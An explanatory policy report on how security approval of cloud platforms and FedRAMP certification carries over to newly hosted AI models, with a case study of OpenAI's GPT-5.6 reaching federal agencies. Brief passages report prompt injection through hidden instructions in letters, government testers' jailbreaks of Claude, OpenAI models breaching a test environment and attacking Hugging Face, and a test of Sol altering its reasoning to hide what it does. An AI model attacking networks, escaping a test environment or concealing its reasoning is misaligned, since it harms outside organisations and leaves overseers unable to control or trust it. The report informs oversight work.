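# Trust inheritance: how approval of a cloud supplier extends to the new AI models it sells

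## How approval of a cloud supplier comes to cover new AI models

Trust inheritance is the practice of treating a new AI model as approved because its supplier, or the service that hosts it, won approval earlier. It arises because a bank or government department that wants a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable at its date) can now often get it through a cloud account it already holds, without signing anything with the company that built it. Its lawyers have already read the account's terms, and its security staff have already examined the infrastructure. The security staff did that work before the model existed, so only some of their conclusions apply to it.

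### Buying a model through the cloud

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage by the amount used, so their customers don't need to run their own servers. The very large ones, mainly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. In *Cloudbusting*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2025) attributes their advantage to the scale of their infrastructure and to expertise from related businesses such as web search. The hyperscalers also develop AI models and have close financial ties to other AI developers.

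Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a model hosting platform, a cloud service that offers many developers' models through one account and contract. Amazon's is called Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, with a catalogue named Model Garden. Morange, in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, counts more than 200 models on Google's platform. The customer's software sends a prompt to the cloud company's address, the company passes it to the model, and the answer comes back the same way. Google Cloud says that customers who pick another developer's model still send their requests to Google's addresses and have no infrastructure to set up. Customers can sometimes switch models by changing a name in a line of code.

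Administrators on Bedrock had to enable each new model by hand until AWS abolished the step on 15 October 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), customers in all ordinary commercial regions now have access by default to every model that AWS runs on their behalf. Under the procedure in AWS's *Request access to models*, an account's first call to a third-party model starts any necessary subscription in the background and counts as acceptance of the developer's licence. Anthropic asks most first-time customers for a short form about the intended use, but a form filed from an organisation's main account covers every account beneath it. Administrators still select models by hand on GovCloud, the separate AWS cloud for US government work, though they can tick a single box to select them all.

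An organisation that wants to decide model by model must therefore write its own rules. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* advises customers who relied on the old page to do so. It considers a list of forbidden models impractical, since someone has to extend it whenever a model comes out, and recommends a rule that blocks everything except a named list. The choice determines whether trust inheritance takes place, because a new model is approved by default under a list of forbidden models but needs a decision under a list of permitted ones. A customer that changes its mind about a model must do more than delete its agreement, because the next call to the model creates the agreement again.

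### OpenAI's models on three clouds

In 2026 this route to OpenAI's models opened to cloud suppliers other than Microsoft. Until 27 April, Microsoft was the only company that could offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls its models, on its own cloud platform (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That day OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it may sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and new products normally ship first on its Azure cloud. It also keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

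OpenAI's frontier models reached Bedrock the next day in a limited preview. General release followed in June for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, on 9 July for the GPT-5.6 family and on 8 September for GPT-6 Astra (Amazon, 2026). Three rounds of new models reached the same customer accounts in little more than three months.

Google followed on 21 October with an agreement that extended OpenAI's reach to customers of all three major US cloud providers, according to Fried's *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) described the initial offer as an invite-only test of three models, open for development and internal trials but closed to production use. The companies planned general availability within weeks, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list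 no such release up to 23 November.

### Why buyers prefer this route

OpenAI and Amazon promote the arrangement largely by pointing to work that customers will not have to repeat. OpenAI (2026) told AWS customers that they could use its models with the security controls, identity systems and procurement processes they already relied on. Amazon said there is "no new security model to learn".

Money is a large part of the appeal. Many big customers have promised to spend a certain amount with a cloud company over a set period, usually in return for a discount. If spending on a model counts towards that commitment, the department that wants the model doesn't need new money for it, at least until the commitment runs out. Amazon counts spending on OpenAI's models in this way, and it charged the same rates as OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 family. Google also counts it and puts everything on one invoice,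 according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*. Google also offers savings plans that lower prices across several developers' models for customers who commit to a monthly sum.

A customer generally has to put a new supplier through a security questionnaire and a legal review, and a public body may also have to run a tender. Buying under an existing contract can avoid much of this because, as Fried notes, the customer needs no separate relationship with OpenAI. The customer's data can also stay where it is. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that many Google Cloud customers want OpenAI's models without having to move their data.

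These reasons are sensible, but none of them concerns how the model behaves, so they would apply equally if the new model were worse than the old one.

### Supplier, hosting service and model

A manager who reports that the organisation "trusts Amazon" with its AI could mean any of three things. Trust in the supplier means expecting Amazon to stay solvent and keep to its contract. Trust in the hosting service means expecting Bedrock to protect the customer's data from leaks and intruders. Trust in the model means expecting it to behave properly, for instance expecting GPT-6 Astra to summarise a medical file without inventing a diagnosis.

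Official language makes it easy to confuse trust in a supplier with trust in its products. Brackett quotes the definition of trust from the US standards agency NIST, "a belief that an entity meets certain expectations", and objects that focusing on entities draws policymakers towards fixed, easily checked attributes, such as the location of a company's headquarters. Security engineers have instead moved towards continual checking. Brackett compares the older approach to a building where visitors sign in once and then wander freely, and the newer one to a building where every room needs its own key. The brief is about clouds, but the comparison also fits AI models. An organisation that admits a model because its host is approved is relying on an earlier check of the host without checking the model itself.

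In practice the three are often divided between companies. Amazon hosts GPT-6 Astra, but AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page in the Bedrock documentation, refers readers to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub for more information. Morange reports that Google Cloud customers can now choose between a version of Anthropic's Claude that Google operates and one that Anthropic operates, so a single cloud relationship can give access to Anthropic's models under either operator.

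Hosts can also differ over who should get a model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called Astra OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability, and reported on 3 September that selected customers would get it before everyone else. Microsoft began with a limited access programme, while Amazon announced general availability on 8 September. An organisation with accounts at both companies could have found access to Astra restricted at Microsoft but open at Amazon. Amazon does restrict some models, and customers must qualify and enrol to use two OpenAI cybersecurity products released on Bedrock in August.

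### Inherited controls and shared responsibility

In security, a control is a protective measure, such as encrypting stored files. An inherited control is one that a customer counts as met for its own system because the cloud provider already meets it. Customers who rent servers don't expect to inspect the locks on the data centre, so they read an auditor's report instead. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, has formalised this practice. Its *Shared responsibility for… AI?* offers customers tools for inheriting the relevant results of their provider's assessment, and extends the scheme to AI.

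AWS uses the same word in its marketing, writing in *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) that OpenAI's models "inherit the enterprise controls customers depend on". The controls it lists include access permissions, private network connections, encryption, activity logs and guardrails, which filter what goes into a model and what comes out. The claim is accurate in that a request passes through the same controls whichever model answers it. But all of these controls are outside the model. Guardrails come closest to governing its behaviour, and a filter that worked well with one model's habits may work less well with another's.

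The customer has to handle whatever it does not inherit from the provider, a division usually called shared responsibility. The provider is responsible for buildings, hardware, networks and the platform, and the customer for its own user accounts and permissions, the data it sends and what it does with the results. Hosted models add another party, the developer, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written separate audit guidance for each role. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) limits the cloud provider's part to the infrastructure and the controls in its own services. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* calls for independent audits of developers at least once a year, covering training environments, data pipelines and material changes such as new model architectures. Under this guidance, an audit of the cloud provider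 does not replace an audit of the developer.

Even together, the two audits leave a gap, because neither auditor knows how a particular office plans to use the model. According to Pogorelec, buyers of OpenAI's models on Google Cloud must find out how each model performs on their own tasks, who can access company information, and what happens to data after the model processes a request.

### What each kind of assessment tests

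| Assessment | Subject | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud security assessment | Access | Who can reach the service and the data? |
| | Encryption | Could an outsider read the data in storage or in transit? |
| | Logging | Is there a record of who used the service, and when? |
| | Data location | In which country or region do storage and processing take place? |
| Model evaluation | Accuracy | How often is the model right on this kind of task? |
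| | Refusals | Does the model turn down harmful requests, and does it also turn down legitimate ones? |
| | Dangerous capabilities | Could the model give real help with, say, a cyberattack? |
| | Unintended actions | If the model can use tools, does it do things that nobody asked for? |

Suppose a benefits agency uses a hosted model to summarise claimants' letters, then replaces it with an agent, an AI system that can carry out a series of steps and act through other software. The agent reads the same letters but also updates the case file and sends the reply. The agency could make this change without leaving Amazon Bedrock. Amazon says GPT-6 Astra can work across applications and, where software has no API, operate it through its ordinary interface.

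If the agent runs on the same service in the same region, the agency's findings on encryption and data location carry over, as do its findings about the provider's staff and their access to agency data. These findings all concern the hosting environment, which has not changed.

Access and logging carry over only in part. The agency can grant permissions through the same system, but the agent needs different ones. The summariser needed to read a letter, while the agent needs to write to case files and send mail in the agency's name. A log of each call was enough for the summariser, but the agency wants a log of each action the agent takes. Amazon says its Managed Agents product supplies one and gives every agent its own identity, but the agency would have to adopt that product or build something like it, and then put someone in charge of reading the log.

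The old model's test results do not carry over to the new one. They show that the old model seldom left an important fact out of a summary, which is no evidence about whether the new model will close the wrong case. Errors also do more harm. A caseworker who doubts a summary can open the letter, but if a payment stops by mistake, the claimant may be the first to notice. Hiding instructions to the AI in a letter is a known form of attack, which could already spoil a summary and could now also trigger an action.

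An agency that had earlier assessed a summariser would have had no reason to ask about some of the relevant safeguards. For example, Google's tool for letting models operate a computer became generally available on 30 October 2026. It has settings that require a person to confirm actions such as financial transactions or changes to data, and administrators can impose those settings on a whole organisation.

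### The case for inheritance, and its condition

Not every new model needs a review from scratch. Releasing a model does not change the data centre or the network, so reviewing them again will mostly produce the same answers and occupy specialists who could be examining what did change. The problem grows with the number of models. The Stack's *Big Cloud™ touts swappable AI models, wants the harness* reports that engineering leaders now mix models according to the task. Bank of America is rebuilding its customer chatbot on a combination of small and large models. Requiring a full supplier review for each model would probably either stop the work or turn the review into a form that people sign without reading.

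A known data boundary is also useful. Amazon says that it does not use customers' GPT-6 Astra data for training and that customers need not share data with OpenAI. Google promises to keep prompts and outputs within designated boundaries. OpenAI makes the same appeal to regulated industries, which need control over who sees sensitive data and how they use it. These are the companies' own assurances, but a customer who has already verified the boundary has more reason to rely on them than one starting afresh. The alternative is often a direct contract with the developer, which puts the agency's letters into a second company's systems, with different staff and one more place where a breach can happen. Brackett warns that customers short of computing power may neglect security to get access quickly. A quick route that has already passed a security review reduces that temptation.

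The best argument, to my mind's eye of a procurement officer, is simpler.

An organisation has to find out whether a model suits its work whether it buys from the developer or through a cloud supplier, but buying through the cloud saves much of the other effort. Evaluating each model is feasible. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* describes how a dedicated group at the software company tests new models for quality and performance, after which those that pass go through privacy, security and contract reviews. Small agencies may not have such a group, and they will be most tempted to rely on the cloud supplier's approval for everything.

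A new model can therefore inherit a finding if what the finding assessed has not changed. A security finding carries over if the service, operator, region and data terms are the same. The customer has to check these even within one platform, because the operator of Claude on Google Cloud can be either Google or Anthropic, and Google applies separate sections of its service terms to some of its own frontier models. Findings about behaviour do not carry over to a new model, because they assess the model itself. Somebody has to test the new model on the task it will do, with the permissions it will have. Not all approval schemes divide findings this way, and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has its own rule for models that a provider adds to an already approved service.

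## FedRAMP's rule for adding models to an approved service

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) exists so that US government agencies don't each have to examine the same cloud service from scratch. A provider assembles a package of security evidence, an independent assessor checks it, and any agency can then rely on it when deciding whether to adopt the service. The White House budget office, OMB, set up the programme in 2011, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. By July 2024, agencies had reused authorisations hundreds of times across more than 300 services, according to *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024). Young, then OMB's director, issued it as memorandum M-24-15, which FedRAMP still cites as the authority for its rules.

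Trust inheritance in FedRAMP is partly a legal duty, because the 2022 law requires an agency to presume that the security assessment in a provider's package is adequate for the agency's own decision. The agency can set this presumption aside only if it has a "demonstrable need" for stricter security or finds the package substantially deficient. The presumption covers only the security assessment, and Young wrote that a FedRAMP authorisation "is not an endorsement of a product or service".

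FedRAMP now calls its decision a certification instead of an authorisation because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people took "authorisation" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. Each agency still issues its own authorisation to operate. Certification has four classes, A to D, and classes B, C and D correspond to the former Low, Moderate and High levels. Providers can qualify through Rev5 or through 20x, the newer route that is due to replace it.

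### Approval before the change

Cloud services change constantly, so FedRAMP needs a rule for which changes require a new review. Under the older procedure, the Significant Change Request, a provider had to get the government's approval before making such a change. FedRAMP keeps the steps online for reference in *Significant Changes*.

The provider first met the agency's authorising official, who accepts security risks on the agency's behalf, and presented an analysis of the change's likely effects. If they agreed that the change was more than routine, the provider filed a formal request and an assessor wrote a test plan. The official had to approve both before the provider could make the change. Afterwards the assessor tested the result, and the official could accept it, demand repairs or make the provider return to the previous version. For a small change, the official could accept a letter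 from the assessor instead of a full test plan and report.

This procedure already distinguished adaptive changes, which adjust a service, from transformative ones, which alter it more deeply, and it listed adding a model to an approved AI service as adaptive. But adaptive changes also needed approval, so the label made little difference to when agencies found out about them. The 2026 rules keep the example word for word but no longer require approval for adaptive changes, so an agency may now learn of one only after the provider has made it.

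### How the 2026 rules classify a change

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, sets out the current procedure. The provider first decides whether a change is significant, meaning likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy. If the change would move the whole service into a different certification class, the provider needs a new assessment. Otherwise, the provider considers whether the change is routine and recurring, then whether it is transformative. Any other significant change is adaptive, the category FedRAMP expects to cover most changes that do not happen regularly.

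| Class of change | What belongs in it | When the provider must give notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular upkeep, such as ordinary software patches or extra capacity | No notice |
| Adaptive | Significant changes without security risks that need assessment in depth | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Changes with security risks that do need assessment in depth | At least 30 business days before starting, and again at least 10 before; then within 5 after finishing and within 5 after completing verification |
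| Certification class change | A move of the whole service to another class | New assessment instead of a notice |

FedRAMP's examples of adaptive changes include "Adding models to existing approved AI services", if the provider does so "without exposing federal customer data to new services". Its examples of transformative changes include adding "a new AI-based capability that impacts federal customer data in a different ..." from what the service already does. FedRAMP gives the examples of integrating a new third-party service and training on federal data.

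A new model therefore fits the adaptive example if Amazon runs it inside Bedrock and handles data as before. A model that its developer runs elsewhere might not fit, because sending federal data to a service outside the certified one would not meet the condition.

The provider decides which class applies, and neither FedRAMP nor an agency has to confirm the choice before the change. FedRAMP's May 2025 draft guidance, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, called the provider "solely responsible" for this decision. Under the final rules, the provider must keep records of how it decided and show them to FedRAMP on request. FedRAMP can require advance approval only as a condition of a corrective action plan or another agreement with the provider.

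FedRAMP's April 2025 draft, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, was stricter than the final notification rules. It required providers who were unsure how to classify a change to use the most serious class that was likely to apply. It also barred them from making a transformative change unless an outside assessor agreed. The final rules omit the first requirement, and they recommend an assessor's review of transformative changes only where the decision needs human judgement.

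In every notice, the provider must identify the service, describe the change and give the reason for it. It must also say which class of change it chose and why, and summarise the effect on customers, including any settings they need to alter. The notice must also include a timetable with plans for checking the affected security measures, a copy of the provider's business or security impact analysis, and the name of the person who approved the change. For an adaptive change, the provider must also summarise any new risks or vulnerabilities it has found.

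### A model added on 7 December 2026

Suppose a provider finishes adding a model to an approved service on Monday 7 December 2026. If the change is adaptive, the provider has until Monday 21 December to report it. Agencies could have access to the model for two weeks before anyone had to tell them about it.

If the change were transformative, agencies would have received the initial plans by 26 October, six weeks before the work began, or by 22 October if Veterans Day and Thanksgiving do not count as business days. The final plans would have followed at least 10 business days before the start, and another notice would be due by 14 December. The choice between the two classes therefore changes the deadline for the first notice by about eight weeks. In an emergency, a provider can make either kind of change immediately and supply the paperwork afterwards.

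The example assumes a provider that has adopted the rules early. Existing certificate holders could adopt them from 4 July 2026 and must do so from 1 January 2027, with a grace period. That period ends on 1 June 2027 for Rev5 services and, for 20x services, when the first independent assessment after 1 January 2027 begins. Providers seeking a new certification have had to follow the rules since July 2026 if they use the 20x route, and must follow them from January 2027 if they use Rev5.

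### Bedrock's approvals in the government cloud

Amazon's GovCloud approvals show how the process worked before the consolidated rules took effect. Bedrock itself received FedRAMP High approval in the western GovCloud region on 1 August 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024). AWS promised agencies access to models from leading AI companies but named none of the models in the announcement.

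Approval of particular models came later. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced on 23 May that two Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models had been approved at the High level and under the Defense Department's own scheme for cloud services. Bedrock's tools for building agents and filtering outputs were approved at the same time. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) added models from OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia on 25 June.

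AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists FedRAMP status model by model, with separate columns for the commercial US regions and GovCloud, and some models lack a mark in one of them. Bedrock's approval in 2024 therefore did not settle the status of every model Amazon added later. Amazon's practice has been more careful than the phrase "existing approved AI services" might suggest. However, the announcements do not describe what anyone tested before approving a model, so they are not evidence that the reviews covered behaviour as well as hosting. Reviewers also had something to examine in the hosting, because the June 2026 models run on Mantle, a newer Bedrock system for running models.

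Models can also be available on GovCloud without being listed as approved. A newsletter from AWS (2026) for the second half of June listed GPT-5.4 as approved but described Claude Opus 4.8, which had just arrived on GovCloud, only as available. AWS publishes availability and certification status on separate pages, so an agency that finds a model in its GovCloud account still has to check whether the certification covers it.

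All these announcements came before 4 July 2026. A provider that follows the new rules can treat an ordinary model addition as an adaptive change and report it afterwards. Amazon could keep listing approvals one model at a time, but the notification rules do not require a separate approval for each.

### Why FedRAMP gave up prior approval

FedRAMP called the old procedure a "devastating bottleneck" that delayed new features, raised costs, and could make services less secure by holding up improvements. A cautious official at one agency could also obstruct a change that every other agency sharing the service wanted. FedRAMP argued that no single agency should have that power.

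Prior approval also gave providers a reason to build separate versions of their products for the government. A provider could keep federal customers on their own version and update everyone else's without waiting for permission. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) described the approval requirement as one of the largest historical incentives for such versions. Separate versions keep agencies off the product the provider works on most, and can leave them with older technology.

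In M-24-15, Young had already instructed FedRAMP to monitor how providers manage change in general, and to let them make individual changes to an approved service without advance approval. The memorandum also discouraged separate government versions, on the grounds that agencies benefit from the maintenance and rapid development that commercial products receive. FedRAMP's board voted to support wide use of the notification process, and the programme hoped that most Rev5 providers would adopt it by the end of 2026.

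Cloud companies also like the change. David Appel, a vice president at AWS, argued in *Reinventing FedRAMP in the Age of AI* that notification would let providers deploy AI updates "without lengthy approval processes". AWS has a commercial interest in this, but its record on GovCloud gives the complaint some support. Amazon made both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generally available to commercial customers in June 2026, while the approvals announced for GovCloud that month covered only GPT-5.4. An older model is not necessarily safer. If its successor is better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document, a long approval process leaves agencies with the more vulnerable model.

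These are good reasons not to reopen the whole security review for every new model, but weaker reasons to wait until after release to tell agencies, since a provider could give them a week's notice without asking anyone's permission.

### The objection that the test follows the data

The condition in the adaptive example concerns where federal data goes. A model that writes summaries and a much more capable one that can operate a computer meet it equally well if they run on the same service and handle data the same way. The condition doesn't require results on the model's accuracy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, and the notice doesn't have to include them.

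The rest of the programme has the same emphasis. Under FedRAMP's guidance on scope, the programme covers an agency's AI coding assistant if the code is private but not if it is public, even though the assistant could introduce the same dangerous error into either. When FedRAMP (2025) created a fast track for AI chat services, it set conditions on agency demand, single sign-on, access controls and separation of customer data, but not on how well the underlying model performed.

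This division of labour is sensible for a cloud security programme, and few people would want FedRAMP's assessors to grade summaries of benefit claims. But a model's abilities can themselves create a security risk. An agent with permission to change records can corrupt them without sending any data to a new service. Protecting records from improper changes is part of information security, and FedRAMP's assessments are supposed to cover it.

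Under FedRAMP's wording, a conscientious provider could conclude that a far more capable model is a transformative change, even if it handles data exactly as its predecessor did. The definitions quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, depend on whether a change introduces "substantive potential security risks" that need assessment in depth. FedRAMP also treats a change to a service's risk profile, or to what customers must do to stay secure, as a sign that the change is transformative.

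But it would be choosing the slower route, even though one of the adaptive examples matches its situation almost exactly and its competitors may already be offering the model. I think the objection is wrong about what the rules permit but largely right about what they encourage.

The value of an inherited approval also depends on how sound the original approval was. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (2026), a ProPublica investigation by Renee Dudley and Doris Burke, examined FedRAMP's approval of a major Microsoft cloud product. Government reviewers had complained in 2024 of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and could not vouch for the product's security, but it was approved anyway. The investigation shows that an "existing approved" service may still have unanswered security questions, and adding a model does not require anyone to revisit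 them. Because the investigation was about cloud security, it is not evidence against any particular model.

### What agencies still have to judge

FedRAMP's defenders can reply that certification was never meant to be the final decision. An agency must issue its own authorisation to operate, and its officials remain responsible for the risks they accept. An early 2026 version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, expected these officials to allow for the risk that a provider would change its service later. Providers must also publish quarterly reports that list, among other things, their transformative changes. FedRAMP's draft rules for agencies (2026) would require them to review each report and notify the programme of any concern serious enough to make them stop using a service.

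This is a substantial answer to the objection, because the agency knows whether it wants a model to summarise letters or to stop payments, and FedRAMP does not. The presumption of adequacy also does not prevent the agency from running its own tests. A provider's security package contains no findings about how well a model handles benefit claims, so an agency can accept everything in the package and still refuse to use the model.

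It is less clear that agencies will have the information they need. Under the draft rules, an agency could not impose extra security requirements on a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, found a demonstrable need. It would also have to tell FedRAMP whenever it asked a provider for material beyond what the programme requires. Agencies could still ask about a model's behaviour, but both rules would add some work for officials who do. According to AWS's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, agencies must fill in a form to get the documentation behind the company's change notices. Even with that documentation, an agency would have to get evidence about behaviour from the developer, its own tests or terms in its contract.

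The timing of the notice matters less on GovCloud, where an agency can test a new model before turning it on. Amazon's commercial US regions also hold a FedRAMP certification, at Class C, but new models there are on by default. If an agency uses those regions without a list of permitted models, its staff could be using a new model before the notice arrives.

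## OpenAI's GPT-5.6: from restricted release to government use

Over two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from a preview restricted at the US government's request to a tool that federal employees could use at work. It reached them under an authorisation that OpenAI had announced in April, when GPT-5.5 was its best model. The government tested GPT-5.6 before the wide release, but separately from that authorisation, and it is unclear whether the agencies buying the model saw the results.

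### From preview to general release

GPT-5.6 has three versions: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Before the launch, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the models only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on the market.

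The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon Bedrock was one way to get access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving customers one by one. This briefly suspended trust inheritance, because a company with a Bedrock account, a signed contract and a finished security review still needed the government's agreement to get GPT-5.6.

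OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, developers and people defending computer networks. The company agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

On 7 July, after more testing and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who confirmed that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars any mandatory federal licence for releasing AI models. Both accounts may be accurate, since OpenAI could have waited for approval without being legally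 required to.

Federal customers got the models on 10 July, one day after the public, according to an OpenAI spokesperson cited in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. In late July, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) got access to several of the models, including Sol. HHS had bought OpenAI's products through OneGov, a GSA programme that gets agencies temporary discounts and requires suppliers to have FedRAMP certification. In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a new multi-year agreement with GSA that removes the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage. If OpenAI keeps releasing models at its 2026 pace, the models covered will probably change several times before the agreement ends.

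### The attack on Hugging Face

Nextgov/FCW also reported that a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The attack followed a breach from a testing environment. The article gives no exact date for the attack, but places it weeks before the models became available for government work.

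FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an industry conference on 23 July that AI developers must devote strong security resources to building and testing models. His message to any company with the wrong approach was "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". OpenAI's service is still certified in FedRAMP's marketplace. There is a reasonable argument for this, because the attack began in a test environment and did not expose a hole in the service that agencies use. But an agency about to give Sol to its whole staff would want to consider the attack as evidence of what Sol can do in combination with other models, and of how well OpenAI contained them.

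### What the earlier authorisation covered

OpenAI, rather than a hyperscaler, holds the certification for its cloud service, ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform. As recently as 2025, FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* explained that developers without a certification typically had to reach agencies through cloud companies that had already passed review. OpenAI was the first company to enter FedRAMP's fast track for AI services, where it did not need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP lists the service as certified since 9 January 2026, and OpenAI announced the Moderate level on 27 April.

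In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the decision was based on security indicators, automated checks that the service met them, and continuing information about how the company runs it. Agencies could examine this evidence "without starting from scratch". OpenAI also said it would add features by notifying FedRAMP of changes. A source told Nextgov/FCW that certifications apply to the cloud service in FedRAMP's marketplace. GPT-5.6 was therefore added to an approved service, and FedRAMP's rules normally treat such an addition as an adaptive change.

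Trust inheritance evidently does not need a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler's route was also no faster here. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced the same three models for its government cloud on 9 September, two months after OpenAI's own customers had them. Anthropic also sells to agencies directly. When it added its Fable 5.1 model to Claude for Government, its head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, said that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). A FedRAMP level cannot establish whether an organisation is ready to use a model, and Carlson also said that some organisations were not yet ready for the models' full capabilities.

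OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that government agencies using the company's command-line coding tool must install one specific version and leave the configuration file unmodified. They can run the tool with the latest model family and use new snapshots as they come out, but "Legacy models are not available". An agency therefore cannot count on keeping the model it tested, even though the version of the tool is fixed.

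Some of the restrictions limit what a badly behaved model could do. ChatGPT on the government service offers only its chat mode, and its web search uses stored pages instead of the live internet. Those protections apply to GPT-5.6 as they did to GPT-5.5. They help less with the API, which OpenAI recommends for building AI into case management and other systems, because there the agency's own software controls what the model can access.

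### Who tested the model itself

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 before the wide release. CAISI works under voluntary agreements with developers, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

Government testers can get much deeper access than customers. CyberScoop reported that one developer gave British officials prototype safeguards and test models with no guardrails. Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to Claude at different stages of development. The researchers found several ways to get past Claude's protections with hidden instructions, and a new universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

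Axios reported that CAISI had tested GPT-5.6, but not what CAISI looked for or found. The White House had asked for the restricted release because of security concerns, so the tests presumably focused on security. Even if the results on hacking were reassuring, HHS could not have learned from them whether Sol could summarise a medical study without mistakes.

OpenAI's testing is more visible because it publishes a system card describing the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The company reported spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it hired outside experts to attack the safeguards by hand. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach "Critical", the threshold in its safety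 framework for the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

The company added that such thresholds can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved several models, fits that warning. The browser test results may still be correct, because they measured what Sol did alone against different targets.

A buyer could also find less flattering results in the system card. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* highlighted a test of how well a model can alter its written reasoning when told to, which OpenAI uses as a rough measure of the model's ability to hide what it is doing. Sol succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. The rate is still low, but it is about three times that of GPT-5.5, and the same authorisation covered both models.

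However, the system card is the seller's own evidence, and OpenAI says the exact safeguards vary between models. An agency relying on the card would need to confirm which safeguards the government service uses.

It is harder to tell what the agencies did. Nextgov/FCW's account mentions no assessment of GPT-5.6 by HHS or any other agency. Federal access came one day after the public release, which left almost no time for an assessment, though HHS had about two more weeks. FedRAMP lists only one agency authorisation letter for OpenAI's service. OpenAI offers agencies material on the service's security, its features and the division of responsibilities, but does not mention CAISI's results as part of that material.

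### The framework that the White House has not released

The June executive order told federal agencies to set up a framework for testing AI models before release. Under the framework, developers could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful new models for up to 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). Such a framework could also settle who receives the test results. The seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" is dated 31 July, too late for the GPT-5.6 models, which had gone on general release three weeks earlier.

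The date is public only because of a lawsuit. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued. It also asked which "trusted partners" the government had chosen and what legal authority the framework rested on. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not release even parts of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). For the framework itself, the government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and privileged internal documents.

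Some secrecy is justified, since a list of the attacks that worked on a model would help attackers. But the government could explain who runs the tests, what they cover and whether agencies receive the results, because none of that would reveal an attack. Officials may share more with each other than they publish, but outsiders have no way to check, and neither do the state and local governments that can now buy OpenAI's service on the same terms as federal agencies.

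### The Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots

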